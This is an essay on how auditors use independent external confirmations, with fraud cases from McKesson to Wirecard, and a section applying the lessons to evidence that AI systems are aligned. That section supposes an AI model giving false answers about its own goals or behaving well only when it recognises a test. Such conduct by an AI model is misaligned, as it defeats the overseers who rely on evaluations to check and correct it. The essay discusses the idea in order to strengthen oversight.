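# Independent Confirmation and Self-Produced Evidence in Audits, and What They Mean for AI Safety Claims

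## What a confirmation is and why auditors trust it above a company's own records

In an audit of financial statements, an independent accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. The company's managers write these, and they or their staff also supply most of the evidence the auditor can check the accounts against, such as ledgers, invoices, contracts and the bank statements in the finance department's files. To get evidence directly from someone outside the company, the auditor can use an external confirmation, which means writing to a third party, such as the bank that supposedly holds the company's cash, and asking for a direct reply about one specific fact.

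Claims about AI safety raise a similar difficulty. A developer (a company that trains an AI model and decides on its release) may report that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals and stays within the limits its developer intends. Most of the supporting tests and logs come from that same developer, and some come from AI systems. Financial auditors have had most of a century to learn how outside evidence helps and how people fake it.

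### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the American board that regulates auditors of listed companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, defines evidence as all the information an auditor uses in reaching an opinion, including information that contradicts the managers' claims. The auditor needs enough evidence, and it has to be relevant to the claim and reliable. More evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality (paragraph .05).

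Paragraph .08 ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else, and an original document is more reliable than a photocopy or a scan. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

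A bank balance shows why the first rule is sensible. The bank keeps its own record of the account for its own purposes, and if it overstates the balance in a letter to the auditor, it acknowledges a debt it does not owe. The company's finance director also has a record, but has reasons to prefer a large figure.

But the ranking holds only "in general". Under the same standard, reliability depends on the nature and source of the evidence and on the circumstances in which the auditor obtains it. The reliability of a particular bank letter therefore depends on whether the bank wrote it, whether the person who signed it looked at the account, and whether anyone at the bank owes the company a favour. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do further work when conditions suggest that a document may not be authentic. They must also weigh any disclaimer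 that an outsider attaches to a reply.

A large category of evidence falls between the bank's letter and the company's ledger. This evidence comes from outside but reaches the auditor through the company, such as a bank statement that the finance department downloads and forwards. Paragraph .10A requires the auditor to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it, and then to test whether it was modified or test the controls against modification. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) by the Wisconsin accountants' institute (WICPA).

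Many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing, where ISA 500 covers evidence and ISA 505 covers external confirmations. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, states that its *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021) conforms with ISA 505. The wording on reliability is cautious here too. The Irish regulator's draft, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 505* (2024), says that corroboration from a source independent of the company "may increase" the assurance that an auditor draws from accounting records or from what managers say. The international board, the IAASB, is partway through revising both standards. It published a draft of a new ISA 500 in August (IAASB, 2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the revision of ISA 505 for the first quarter of 2028.

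### A confirmation step by step

Suppose that a company's balance sheet shows $40 million in an account at a bank. The auditor then goes through six steps.

1. Select the item. Here there is one account, and it is large. A company with thousands of customers needs a sample.
2. Choose the confirming party, the outsider who is to be asked, and find an address. The party has to know the fact in question. An address from the company's own files carries a risk, because whoever invented the account could have invented the address.
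3. Send the request directly, by post or electronically. Many requests now travel through an intermediary, a firm that carries them between auditors and banks.
4. Receive the reply directly. A letter that the company passes on is weaker evidence, whoever signed it.
5. Evaluate the reply. The auditor compares the figure with the books, investigates any difference, and considers whether the reply really came from the bank.
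6. Follow up silence or a partial answer. The auditor may write again, and may look for other evidence, such as a customer's later payment of the debt.

The auditor has to perform the third and fourth steps without the company's help. PCAOB (2023), the release that introduced the current American confirmation rule, makes the auditor responsible for selecting the items, sending the requests and receiving the replies. It also reports that PCAOB inspectors kept finding faults in confirmation work, and that some enforcement cases concerned auditors who had given up control of the process.

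Confirmation requests come in three forms. In a positive request, the auditor asks the recipient to reply in every case, usually to say whether a stated figure is right. A blank request is a positive request that leaves out the figure, so the recipient has to look it up. In a negative request, the auditor asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees.

Each form has drawbacks. Ciferi's *ISA 505 External Confirmations Guide*, a vendor guide, describes the trade-off between the first two. A recipient who sees a figure may agree without checking it, while a blank form makes the recipient look at the records but gets fewer replies. The negative form has a more basic weakness, because silence can mean that the recipient agreed, threw the letter away or never received it. It works better when the recipient has a reason to complain. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, from the English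 accountants' institute, gives retail bank deposits as a common use, where the worry is that the bank has recorded too little. A depositor whose recorded balance is too low will probably write back, but a customer whose recorded debt is too low probably will not.

Ireland has now prohibited negative requests, according to CPA Ireland's *IAASA issue revised ISA (Ireland) 505*. In Armitage's questionnaire survey, *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, working auditors rated negative requests well below positive ones. They also believed that both forms catch errors at rates 20 to 40 percentage points higher than empirical studies have found, which suggests that the profession trusts confirmation more than its performance justifies.

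### McKesson and Robbins

American auditors were writing to their clients' banks and customers before the First World War, but they did so by choice. It became a requirement because of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an old drug company whose shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud under his own name. Three of his brothers helped him under assumed names, two as company employees and one from outside.

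The fraud came to light in December 1938. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, heard 46 witnesses and published a 501-page report, which SEC (1940) summarizes. According to that summary, as reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), the brothers had invented an entire foreign trade in crude drugs. McKesson pretended to buy the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who supposedly kept them in their own warehouses. A firm called W. W. Smith & Company supposedly sold them abroad, and a Montreal bank called Manning & Company supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. All seven firms were fictitious or fronts, and one of the brothers ran their offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts.

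The company reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937. About $19 million of that did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (debts owed by customers) and $75,000 in the bank. The invented sales for the year came to $18.2 million.

The paperwork looked convincing. In March 1939 the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members a confidential letter listing what the auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., said they had seen: a sales contract, a guarantee from Smith's supposed parent company in Liverpool, a credit report on that parent, board minutes approving Manning as a depository, monthly statements from Manning, invoices and shipping notices. The customers also seemed to pay on time. When the truth came out, one Price Waterhouse man protested that the crude drug department was "the best-run department in the business", according to TIME's *Price, Water-house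 Pays*.

The file also held confirmations. The auditors testified that the five Canadian suppliers had mailed letters about the stock in their warehouses directly to the auditors' offices. The letters were forged, but they would rank near the top under today's AS 1105 because they appeared to be original documents from outside parties that the auditors had received directly. The SEC concluded that confirming a balance at the bank, Manning, had been no basis for believing in the transactions behind it.

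The auditors had not written to the customers. Musica used the names of real foreign firms that had done no such business with McKesson, so letters to their real addresses would very likely have brought denials. The auditors raised the idea with Coster, who asked them not to do it. They thought it unnecessary anyway, because the accounts looked healthy and Smith had guaranteed them against losses of up to $900,000. They also didn't inspect the stock or question the employees who were said to have counted it. According to Clikeman's *McKesson & Robbins*, the company's own treasurer did the most to uncover the fraud. Investigators later found that a supposed Canadian warehouse's only mailing address was in New York, according to a press cable in Papers Past, *AMERICAN DRUG FIRM FAILS* (1938).

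Price Waterhouse argued that no ordinary audit could be expected to detect a conspiracy led by the company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the extra work. Others concluded that only a check of every transaction would have caught it. The SEC rejected both positions. It accepted that the auditors had largely followed the procedures then considered mandatory, but blamed them for a lack of vigilance and curiosity. It added that if the same staff had checked every transaction, they would only have examined more of the same fictitious documents. When a business runs through agents the auditor doesn't know, the auditor has to establish by completely independent means that those agents are reliable.

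The profession had already changed its rules by then. The Institute's council adopted new procedures in May 1939, and its members approved them in modified form in September. The text, reprinted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), made direct confirmation of receivables a generally accepted procedure wherever it was practicable and reasonable and the amounts were significant. For goods in outside hands, the auditor could rely on written confirmation from the warehouse, but now had to make supplementary inquiries as well if the amounts were significant. The committee had evidently taken the forged supplier letters into account. Its tone was otherwise defensive, and it wrote that existing practice had proved sufficient with very few exceptions and that the new steps would cost businesses money.

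Confirmation soon proved to have practical limits. The American Institute of Accountants' *Confirmation of public utility accounts receivable* (1942) discusses a utility with some 50,000 customers, most of them owing a few dollars. The institute's committee thought a few hundred letters to the small accounts would be enough if the company's internal controls were good. It thought the large customers needed fuller treatment, partly because they kept their own books and could give an informed answer.

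### Five ways a confirmation fails

The following list is new and does not appear in any standard. It uses five headings to group the warnings that standard-setters give in different places.

If the address is false, the request never reaches the real confirming party, or the reply doesn't come from it. Letters to the five Canadian suppliers, for example, went to a Musica brother. This is why auditors insist on direct contact, and why email is awkward. According to the ICAEW guidance, an auditor may have trouble establishing who sent an email and with what authority.

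An altered reply is a true answer from the right party that somebody changes on its way to the auditor. Preferring originals to copies guards against this, as do the tests for modification in paragraph .10A and techniques such as encryption and digital signatures.

The third failure, a colluding confirmer, defeats all of those precautions because the reply comes from the right party and nobody has altered it. US Foodservice, an American subsidiary of the Dutch grocer Ahold, overstated the promotional payments its suppliers owed it. *Liability for False Vendor Confirmations* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2006) reports that in late 2005 the SEC charged 16 employees of those suppliers with knowingly confirming overstated amounts to the auditors. The SEC alleged that the company had pressured some suppliers and given others side letters with private assurances. A supplier that depends on a company's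 orders is not independent of it, even though it is a separate business. In the best-known later case, auditors of the German payments company Wirecard accepted confirmations that should have carried no weight, from a trustee that held no money.

A confirmer can also be honest but uninformed. The word "knowledgeable" in paragraph .08 is meant to exclude such people. Someone who signs a stated balance without checking the ledger tells the auditor nothing, and a householder with a five-dollar electricity bill may be unable to check the balance at all.

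The last way a confirmation can fail is that the reply is true but about something other than what is at issue. A customer who confirms a debt has not confirmed that it can pay. At McKesson, the bank balance was $75,000 and the invented sales were $18 million, so even an honest confirmation of the balance would have been almost no evidence about the sales. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* notes that more relevant information is sometimes less reliable, and vice versa. There is therefore always a temptation to settle for an easy, trustworthy confirmation of the wrong fact.

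### How much a yes is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what these failures do to the value of a reply:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(yes | claim true) / P(yes | claim false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the auditor hears back, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(yes | claim true) is the chance of a yes if the money is in the account, and P(yes | claim false) is the chance of a yes if it is not. How much a yes changes the odds depends only on the ratio of these two chances. If a source says yes to nearly all claims, true or false, its yes is almost no evidence.

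Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is false, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. An honest, well-informed bank confirms the claim 95% of the time when it is true (slips and late entries account for the rest) and 1% of the time when it is false. A confirmation is therefore 95 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 380 to 1 and lowers the chance that the claim is false from 20% to about 0.3%.

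If the company controls the reply, a true claim still gets a yes 95% of the time, but a false one gets a yes 90% of the time. The ratio of the two is barely above 1, so a yes lowers the chance that the claim is false only from 20% to 19%. The letter in the auditor's file looks the same whether or not the company controlled the reply.

Usually the auditor does not know which case applies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company controls the channel. A false claim then gets a yes 45.5% of the time, halfway between 1% and 90%, and one yes lowers the doubt to about 11%. A second yes through the same channel lowers it only to about 10%, because a company that controlled the first reply controls the second too. If the second yes comes through an independent channel, with a separate 50% chance of company control, the doubt falls to about 5%. Ten yeses through the first channel would still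 leave it at about 7%. This arithmetic explains paragraph .05 and the SEC's remark that more checking at McKesson would have turned up more of the same fictitious documents.

Even a small suspicion that the company controls the reply makes a confirmation much weaker. If the chance is only 10%, the doubt left after one yes is about 2.5%, roughly ten times what would remain after a yes from an honest bank. The same formula applies to silence after a negative request. If six recipients in ten never read the letter, at least 60% of wrong balances and nearly all correct ones produce no reply, so silence lowers the doubt from 20% to about 13% at best.

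Auditors do not calculate like this in practice, and the calculation is weak because it relies on the chance of control, which nobody can look up. Auditors also have to judge whether channels are independent, and they can get it badly wrong. Smith, Manning and the five suppliers looked like seven separate outsiders vouching for one another, but all seven were one channel.

### Alignment evidence and its two audited entities

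Alignment evidence consists of the test results, logs, experiments and arguments offered to show that an AI system is aligned. An auditor would call most of it information produced by the company. The developer's staff train the model, choose many of the tests, run them on computers the developer controls, keep the logs and decide which results to publish. An outsider who reads the published results is like an auditor who has been given the company's own well-kept ledger.

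AI systems now produce part of this evidence, largely because of its volume. One round of testing can generate more transcripts than a team could read before a release, so developers have a model grade them. Models can also write the test scenarios, search logs for suspicious actions and run experiments. Some evidence, such as a model's answers to questions about its own aims, can come only from the model under test.

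So an audit of an alignment claim has two audited entities, the developer and the AI system that produced the evidence. The developer has the usual motives of a company with a product to sell. The AI system is a separate source of error, because a model with goals its developers did not intend might give false answers about them, or might behave well only when it recognises a test. The second possibility is called evaluation awareness, and audits of human staff face a similar problem. The PCAOB cautions in paragraph .16 that being watched may change how people carry out a procedure. Paragraph .17 adds that inquiry of company personnel is not enough by itself, and asking a model whether it is aligned is the same kind of inquiry.

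A developer and its model can each mislead without the other. An honest developer may report good results from a model that performs well only under test, and a developer with a well-behaved model may publish only its favorable results. A confirming party therefore has to be independent of both, and being a separate organization is not enough. If an outside laboratory repeats the developer's tests but grades the transcripts with the developer's own model, its agreement with the developer's results is not evidence that the grader was right.

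The confirming party also needs its own records. A bank can confirm a balance to an auditor because it already tracks that balance for its own purposes. Nobody outside an AI developer keeps a record of what a model is trying to do. At most, outsiders have records of what a model did in tests they ran or on any of their machines it happened to reach.

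## Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine Financial: bank replies the bank never sent

Bank balances should be easy to confirm, but in three frauds that came to light between 2003 and 2012, an auditor or a regulator relied on a balance confirmation that the bank had not written. The missing money was about $4.9 billion at the Italian food company Parmalat, about $1 billion at the Indian software company Satyam and about $200 million at the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group.

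### Parmalat

Parmalat, Italy's largest food company, claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002, in an account belonging to its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat Financing Corporation. According to the SEC's complaint, the account did not exist. Shareholders who sued put the invented account at almost 40% of Parmalat's total assets, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

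The evidence for the account was a document dated 6 March 2003, apparently from Bank of America. Bonlat's auditor, the Italian member firm of the Grant Thornton network, used it as a basis for certifying Bonlat's 2002 accounts, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*. The forgery seems to have been unsophisticated. Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy* cites the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore for the claim that someone at the company had copied the bank's logo with a scanner.

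The route of Grant Thornton's original request is the least clear part of the case. Bank of America had no account for Bonlat, so its staff should have said so if the request reached them. So either nobody at the bank saw the request, or somebody replaced the bank's answer with the forged letter on its way to the auditors. Both would be hard to arrange unless the company handled the post or supplied the address. The letter did not come from the bank in either case, so Parmalat belongs under false address among the five ways a confirmation fails.

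The letter worked for about nine months. Parmalat had meanwhile invented a Cayman investment fund called Epicurum to take over some of its fictitious assets, and in November 2003 the fund attracted the attention of auditors and the Italian market regulator, according to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*. Parmalat was also trying to sell $100 million of notes to investors, which was odd for a company that claimed to have almost €4 billion in the bank. The SEC says the sale failed after the auditors raised questions about some of the accounts.

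On 17 December 2003 Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the Bonlat account. The bank answered the same day that it had no such account and that the March document was not authentic. Asking the bank directly in March would presumably have settled the matter then. The CFO's *Parmalat* reports that Bank of America had contacted Grant Thornton about a document as early as November. If that document was the Bonlat letter, the auditors had good reason to ask weeks sooner.

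According to Accounting Today's *Parmalat sues GTI, Deloitte*, Grant Thornton's international organisation argued that its member firms were independent and that the Italian firm, which it had since expelled, was solely responsible. It did not defend the audit. Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in Manhattan, later dismissed three lawsuits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton. Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* reports that he described a "massive fraud" in which Parmalat had overstated its assets by more than $16 billion and understated its debt by nearly $10 billion. The Bonlat account, the part that a bank could disprove in one sentence, was less than a third of the overstated assets.

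### Satyam

Satyam Computer Services, based in Hyderabad, sold IT services worldwide, and its shares traded in India and New York. On 7 January 2009 its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, emailed a confession to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator. He wrote that ₹5,040 crore of the ₹5,361 crore in cash and bank balances on Satyam's books did not exist. A crore is ten million, so this was about 50 billion rupees, or roughly $1 billion.

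SEBI then asked the banks, and its order, *In the matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*, compares the books with the banks' own figures for 30 September 2008. Almost all the money was supposed to be in one current account in New York and in fixed-term deposits at five other banks.

| Bank | Type of account | Satyam's books (₹ crore) | Bank's own figure (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Baroda, New York | Current account | 1,782.60 | 50.72 |
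| HSBC | Fixed deposits | 798.95 | nil |
| ICICI Bank | Fixed deposits | 725.30 | nil |
| HDFC Bank | Fixed deposits | 704.16 | nil |
| Citibank | Fixed deposits | 613.32 | 1.32 |
| BNP Paribas | Fixed deposits | 476.64 | 8.64 |

In April 2011 the American audit regulator settled a disciplinary case against five Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) network (PCAOB, 2011). Two of them, Lovelock & Lewes and Price Waterhouse, Bangalore, had audited Satyam. Their audit plan required them to handle the bank confirmations themselves, but they relied on Satyam's managers to send the requests to the banks and to bring back what the managers presented as the banks' replies.

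The company therefore controlled both the confirmation requests and the replies. In a parallel case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff throughout PwC's Indian firms had "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to other clients as well, and had rarely questioned the replies (SEC, 2011). According to the order, the firms' annual quality reviews did not catch the practice until after Raju's confession.

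SEBI alleged that the auditors had bank confirmations of the New York account for only 12 of 34 quarters, and that all of them had come through Satyam. It said they were photocopies of emails that Bank of Baroda had supposedly sent to Satyam's representative in New York, who forwarded them to Hyderabad. The bank told SEBI that it had never received a request from the auditors. The audit firm replied that SEBI had not produced the emails, and that the confirmations had looked genuine.

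Satyam also received two sets of statements for that account. The bank emailed a correct daily statement, which the accounts department printed and filed. A monthly statement, with extra receipts added, came by internal courier from the chairman's office. Satyam's staff used the monthly version to close the books and gave the auditors reconciliations based on it. SEBI alleged that the auditors knew of entries that staff had reversed because the two versions differed. The auditors denied this and said they had never known a daily statement existed.

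Satyam is a mixed case. The monthly statements are an altered reply, since someone added entries to a real account before the auditors saw it. The confirmation letters fit better under false address because, as far as anyone has shown, the banks did not write them.

Unlike Parmalat's auditors, Satyam's had genuine bank letters in their files, because some banks wrote to them directly. A New York Times report reposted by TaxGuru gives the SEC's two examples. BNP Paribas reported a balance of $11.2 million on 31 March 2007, when Satyam claimed $108.6 million. A year later Citibank reported $330,172, and Satyam claimed more than 460 times as much. The World's *Pricewaterhouse fined for Satyam fraud fiasco* (2016) gives the same Citibank figures in round numbers. The auditors did not follow up on either discrepancy.

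For the six quarters from June 2007 to September 2008, SEBI listed which of Satyam's five deposit banks had written directly to the auditors in the format the auditors had asked for. HSBC and BNP Paribas had done so in five quarters each, and the other three banks in one quarter each, for a total of 13 direct letters out of a possible 30. SEBI alleged that the deposit balances in the direct letters were complete and correct, while the letters that came through Satyam matched the false books.

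The false letters also had visible faults. One from ICICI Bank, dated October 2006, did not name the company whose balance it confirmed. Others carried a head office address, although the auditors had written to a branch, or gave one total for more than 20 deposits without any deposit numbers. At the criminal trial, a BNP Paribas branch manager denied that his bank had issued the documents bearing its name. Rediff (2010) reported that the letterhead carried the email address of a chief executive who had left in 2002.

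SEBI's order sets out Price Waterhouse's answer to most of this. Price Waterhouse said the two sets of letters were complementary because they covered different accounts at different branches. It said the direct letters dealt mainly with current accounts and short-term deposits, so the team was not surprised that the long-term deposits were missing. This explanation is not absurd, since a large company may well have several accounts at one bank. But according to SEBI, nothing in the direct letters indicated that they gave only part of a balance, and a phone call to the bank would have settled the question.

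The firm also argued that its main evidence was the deposit receipts, which its staff inspected in person, and that the letters were only an additional check. But the receipts also came from Satyam, and SEBI considered them fabricated. The team had rated cash as relatively low risk because Satyam seemed very profitable and similar companies held as much cash or more. But the profits were false too. Raju confessed that the operating margin for the September 2008 quarter was 3%, not the reported 24%.

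The firm's third argument was that banks often did not answer auditors directly, and that Indian audit firms in general were not following the confirmation standard strictly even as late as 2013. This argument probably has some merit. But by SEBI's count, HSBC and BNP Paribas had answered directly in five quarters out of six, so a lack of direct replies cannot explain much for those two banks at least.

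Customers could also have given the auditors outside evidence. SEBI counted 7,561 fake invoices in Satyam's books, and Raju confessed that Satyam had overstated what customers owed it by ₹490 crore. The SEC found that the auditors had failed to confirm these debts. The audit firm told SEBI that it had written to a sample of customers every year except the 2008 financial year, when it sent none because so few had replied before.

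According to SEBI, the false balances lasted from 2001 to 2008. The confirmation procedure had no part in ending them. In 2008 a partner from another PwC firm warned members of the Satyam audit team that their cash confirmation procedures looked substantially deficient, but they did not change them. The SEC said they could have uncovered the fraud that summer if they had followed the advice. SEBI alleged that on 23 December 2008, two weeks before Raju confessed, an independent director forwarded a whistleblower's description of the fraud to one of the audit partners, and that the auditors did not act on it.

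The auditors would very likely have exposed the fraud if they had kept control of the requests and replies, as their own audit plan required. They did not need to do this in full, because they only had to ask Citibank about the letter already in the file.

The Indian firms paid $7.5 million to the two American regulators and neither admitted nor denied the findings. They said publicly that neither order had found intentional wrongdoing by the firms or their staff, according to Governance Now's *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India* (2011). Business Standard's *SEC censures Satyam* reports that Satyam's managers had created scores of fictitious documents to mislead the auditors. SEBI was harsher in January 2018, when it barred firms practising in India under the Price Waterhouse name from certifying listed companies for two years, as The Hindu reported. The firms said they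 were disappointed, and SEBI's page for its *Order in respect of M/s Price Waterhouse, Bangalore* (2018) lists four appeals.

### Peregrine Financial Group

At Peregrine, the examiners did send their requests themselves. Peregrine was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, and the law required it to keep its customers' money in accounts separate from its own. Russell Wasendorf was its founder, chairman and only shareholder. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, examined the firm, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency, oversaw the market.

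On Friday 6 July 2012 Peregrine reported that it held about $380 million of customers' money, just over half of it at US Bank. *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (Roth, 2012), the NFA president's statement to a Senate committee, puts the true balance there at about $5 million. The CFTC's first complaint gave similar figures, with more than $220 million claimed and about $5.1 million held, according to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. CFTC (2013) puts the average balance since May 2005 at $15.7 million, while Wasendorf was claiming $200 million or more. Over two decades he took more than $215 million from over 24,000 customers.

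Wasendorf explained how he did it in a signed statement that police found with him. He forged bank statements for years before anyone wrote to the bank. When it became common for auditors and regulators to mail confirmation forms to banks, he opened a post office box in the bank's name and printed the box's address on his counterfeit bank statements, according to the copy of his signed statement on the trading forum NexusFi. He also ordered that the real bank statements come to him unopened. He was the only person at the firm with online access to the account, and he told US Bank's staff to deal with nobody else.

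The NFA mailed its requests to this box in 2010 and 2011. It had taken the address from a letter, also forged, in which US Bank appeared to acknowledge that it held the customers' account. The replies reported more than $200 million each time, but the account held less than $10 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Debacle at PFGBest is worst nightmare for client*.

The confirmation request from Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, went to the same box. She let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and choose the recipient, then posted the form in the envelope they gave her. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature on the form and returned it. The order against her, announced in CFTC (2013), treated her handling of the confirmation as improper professional conduct and permanently barred her from practising before the agency.

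Peregrine is the clearest example of a false address. Veraja-Snelling sent the confirmation request herself, a step Satyam's auditors had left to the company, but this made no difference because she had not checked the address. The NFA was more careful and took the address from what looked like a bank document, but that document was part of the same forgery. Either of them could have caught the fraud by looking up US Bank's branch in a directory and calling it.

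Roth argued in the NFA's defence that banks holding customers' funds often use post office boxes for confirmation requests because it helps them control the paperwork. That makes the box less suspicious, but the NFA was still wrong to accept the address without checking it against a source outside Peregrine. Roth also pointed to the quality and range of Wasendorf's forgeries, which included statements, confirmations, cashier's cheques, deposit slips, receipts and print-outs of online balances, all supposedly from US Bank. Peregrine's internal reconciliations matched the forgeries because they were based on them. Roth added that the NFA had followed the industry's standard audit steps and that its own examination had uncovered the fraud, but he conceded to the senators that "the simple fact is that Wasendorf's forgeries fooled us".

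Wasendorf said the forgeries had gone on for nearly 20 years, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*. They ended because the NFA changed how it sent its requests. During an examination that began in mid-June 2012, it told Peregrine's staff it was moving to electronic confirmation through a website. Requests would then go to the bank through an intermediary, bypassing the post office box. The firm had to authorise the change. Wasendorf received the form around the start of July and authorised the change on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving the signed confession.

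Confirmation.com, the company that ran the electronic service, has claimed some of the credit for exposing the fraud. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* reports that Wasendorf resisted the service until the NFA pressed him. The company has an obvious interest in that story, but Roth's chronology is consistent with it. The true balance came from the bank manager by phone, not from the electronic system. After Peregrine reported Wasendorf's suicide attempt, the NFA and the CFTC held a conference call with its staff and told them to go to the bank and put the manager on the line. He gave the current balance and said the 2010 and 2011 confirmations had been inflated too.

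US Bank had kept an accurate record of the account throughout, but the CFTC sued it for unlawfully holding and using the customers' money. In 2015 a federal court ordered the bank to pay the customers $18 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay $18 Million* (2015). Wasendorf pleaded guilty and received a 50-year sentence.

The NFA commissioned an outside review of its Peregrine audits and in January 2013 accepted all 21 recommendations, including one to train its auditors to be more sceptical (National Futures Association, 2013). Within a month of the collapse, the NFA and the exchange operator CME had already agreed to confirm every customer account at every member broker electronically.

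The NFA also proposed a rule that went further, requiring brokers to give their regulator view-only access to the online balances of customers' accounts. The regulator could then check any balance on any day against the broker's daily report, without asking the broker or the bank. This is direct access, meaning that the auditor or regulator reads the outsider's own records instead of asking for a letter about them.

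The idea had also come up in the Satyam case, where SEBI alleged that the auditors could have checked balances through internet banking, as they did for some other clients. The firm replied that SEBI had not shown that Satyam's banks offered internet banking, and that no standard recognised it as a way to verify a balance. Direct access avoids relying on a letter, an envelope or an address. But Peregrine's forgeries included print-outs of the bank's online balance pages, so online access only helps if the regulator itself logs in to the bank's site.

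## Wirecard: confirmations from a trustee that held no money

Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020, mostly did not rely on letters forged in a bank's name, as Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine had. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted for years letters from a small firm in Singapore whose director wrote that he was holding Wirecard's money in trust. Documents in the names of two Philippine banks appeared only in the last months before the collapse, and they were found to be false after EY asked one of the banks to look into them.

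### How an invented profit became a bank balance

When a customer pays a shop by card, an acquirer (a bank or another licensed firm) collects the money through the card network and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. Wirecard owned a bank and did this itself for some of its merchants. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), a study by four German auditors for a parliamentary inquiry, describes a second line of business called third-party acquiring, in which Wirecard found and looked after the merchants and an outside partner handled the payments. The arrangement sounded reasonable because, as Kahn reported in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (2020), the partners supposedly worked in countries where Wirecard had no licence. The three important partners were PayEasy, Al Alam and Senjo.

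KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020) describes the five steps by which the contracts turned this business into money on Wirecard's balance sheet. KPMG, another large audit firm, was investigating Wirecard for the company's supervisory board.

1. A merchant paid a fee, and Wirecard booked the whole fee as its own revenue.
2. The partner earned a commission, which Wirecard booked as a cost.
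3. Wirecard booked the difference as a debt that the partner owed it.
4. Wirecard had promised to cover the partner's losses, for example if payments had to be reversed or a card network imposed a fine. To back that promise, it had to leave cash with a trustee, a third party who holds money for others, in an escrow account.
5. The partner therefore paid most of its debt to the trustee and not to Wirecard.

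A company that invents profits normally has to explain why the cash never arrives. Wirecard's contracts provided an explanation in advance by requiring the company to leave the supposed cash with a trustee in Singapore as security. Every increase in invented sales also justified a larger deposit, and KPMG noticed that the escrow balances had grown roughly in line with the partners' revenue.

According to Wirecard's books, the partners paid about €1 billion into escrow from 2016 to 2018 and only €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. KPMG could trace the €85 million on bank statements, but for the €1 billion it had only the trustee's letters.

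Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million in escrow for 2015. By March 2017, one partner accounted for €334 million in trustee accounts, out of the group's €1.45 billion of cash, according to Financial Times reporting quoted by KPMG. By June 2020, the escrow total was €1.9 billion. On paper, the Asian partner business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. German prosecutors say the rest of the group lost money and depended on bank loans. *A 'rogue employee,' forged signatures* (Batino, Barnert and Syed, 2020) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Wirecard had about €220 million of available cash left when the escrow money disappeared. Less than two years earlier, when it joined Germany's main share index, the DAX, the company had been worth €24.6 billion.

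### Citadelle's two answers

The trustee in Singapore was Citadelle Corporate Services. Its director and only shareholder was R. Shanmugaratnam, who appears in some documents as Shan Rajaratnam. The firm handled company paperwork, such as setting up companies and acting as their corporate secretary. KPMG asked for evidence that Wirecard had checked Citadelle's finances and reliability before trusting it with the money, and received none.

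On 23 February 2016 EY asked Citadelle in writing to confirm the balance of all accounts that Wirecard or its subsidiaries held there at the end of 2015, with a breakdown by company. Judging by the passages quoted in a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, EY seems to have left the figures for Citadelle to fill in, as auditors do in a blank request.

In late March Shanmugaratnam replied in writing, correctly, that at the end of 2015 "there was no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in Citadelle's accounts. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and later became the main prosecution witness in Munich, said that the conspirators in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate, and that the reply "caused a lot of action" inside Wirecard.

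On 29 March EY emailed Wirecard about the contradiction and asked it to "clarify the matter". Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, answered that Citadelle had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would surely receive a second confirmation, because Citadelle always handled these things in two departments. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant. Von Erffa is on trial in Munich and denies taking part in the fraud.

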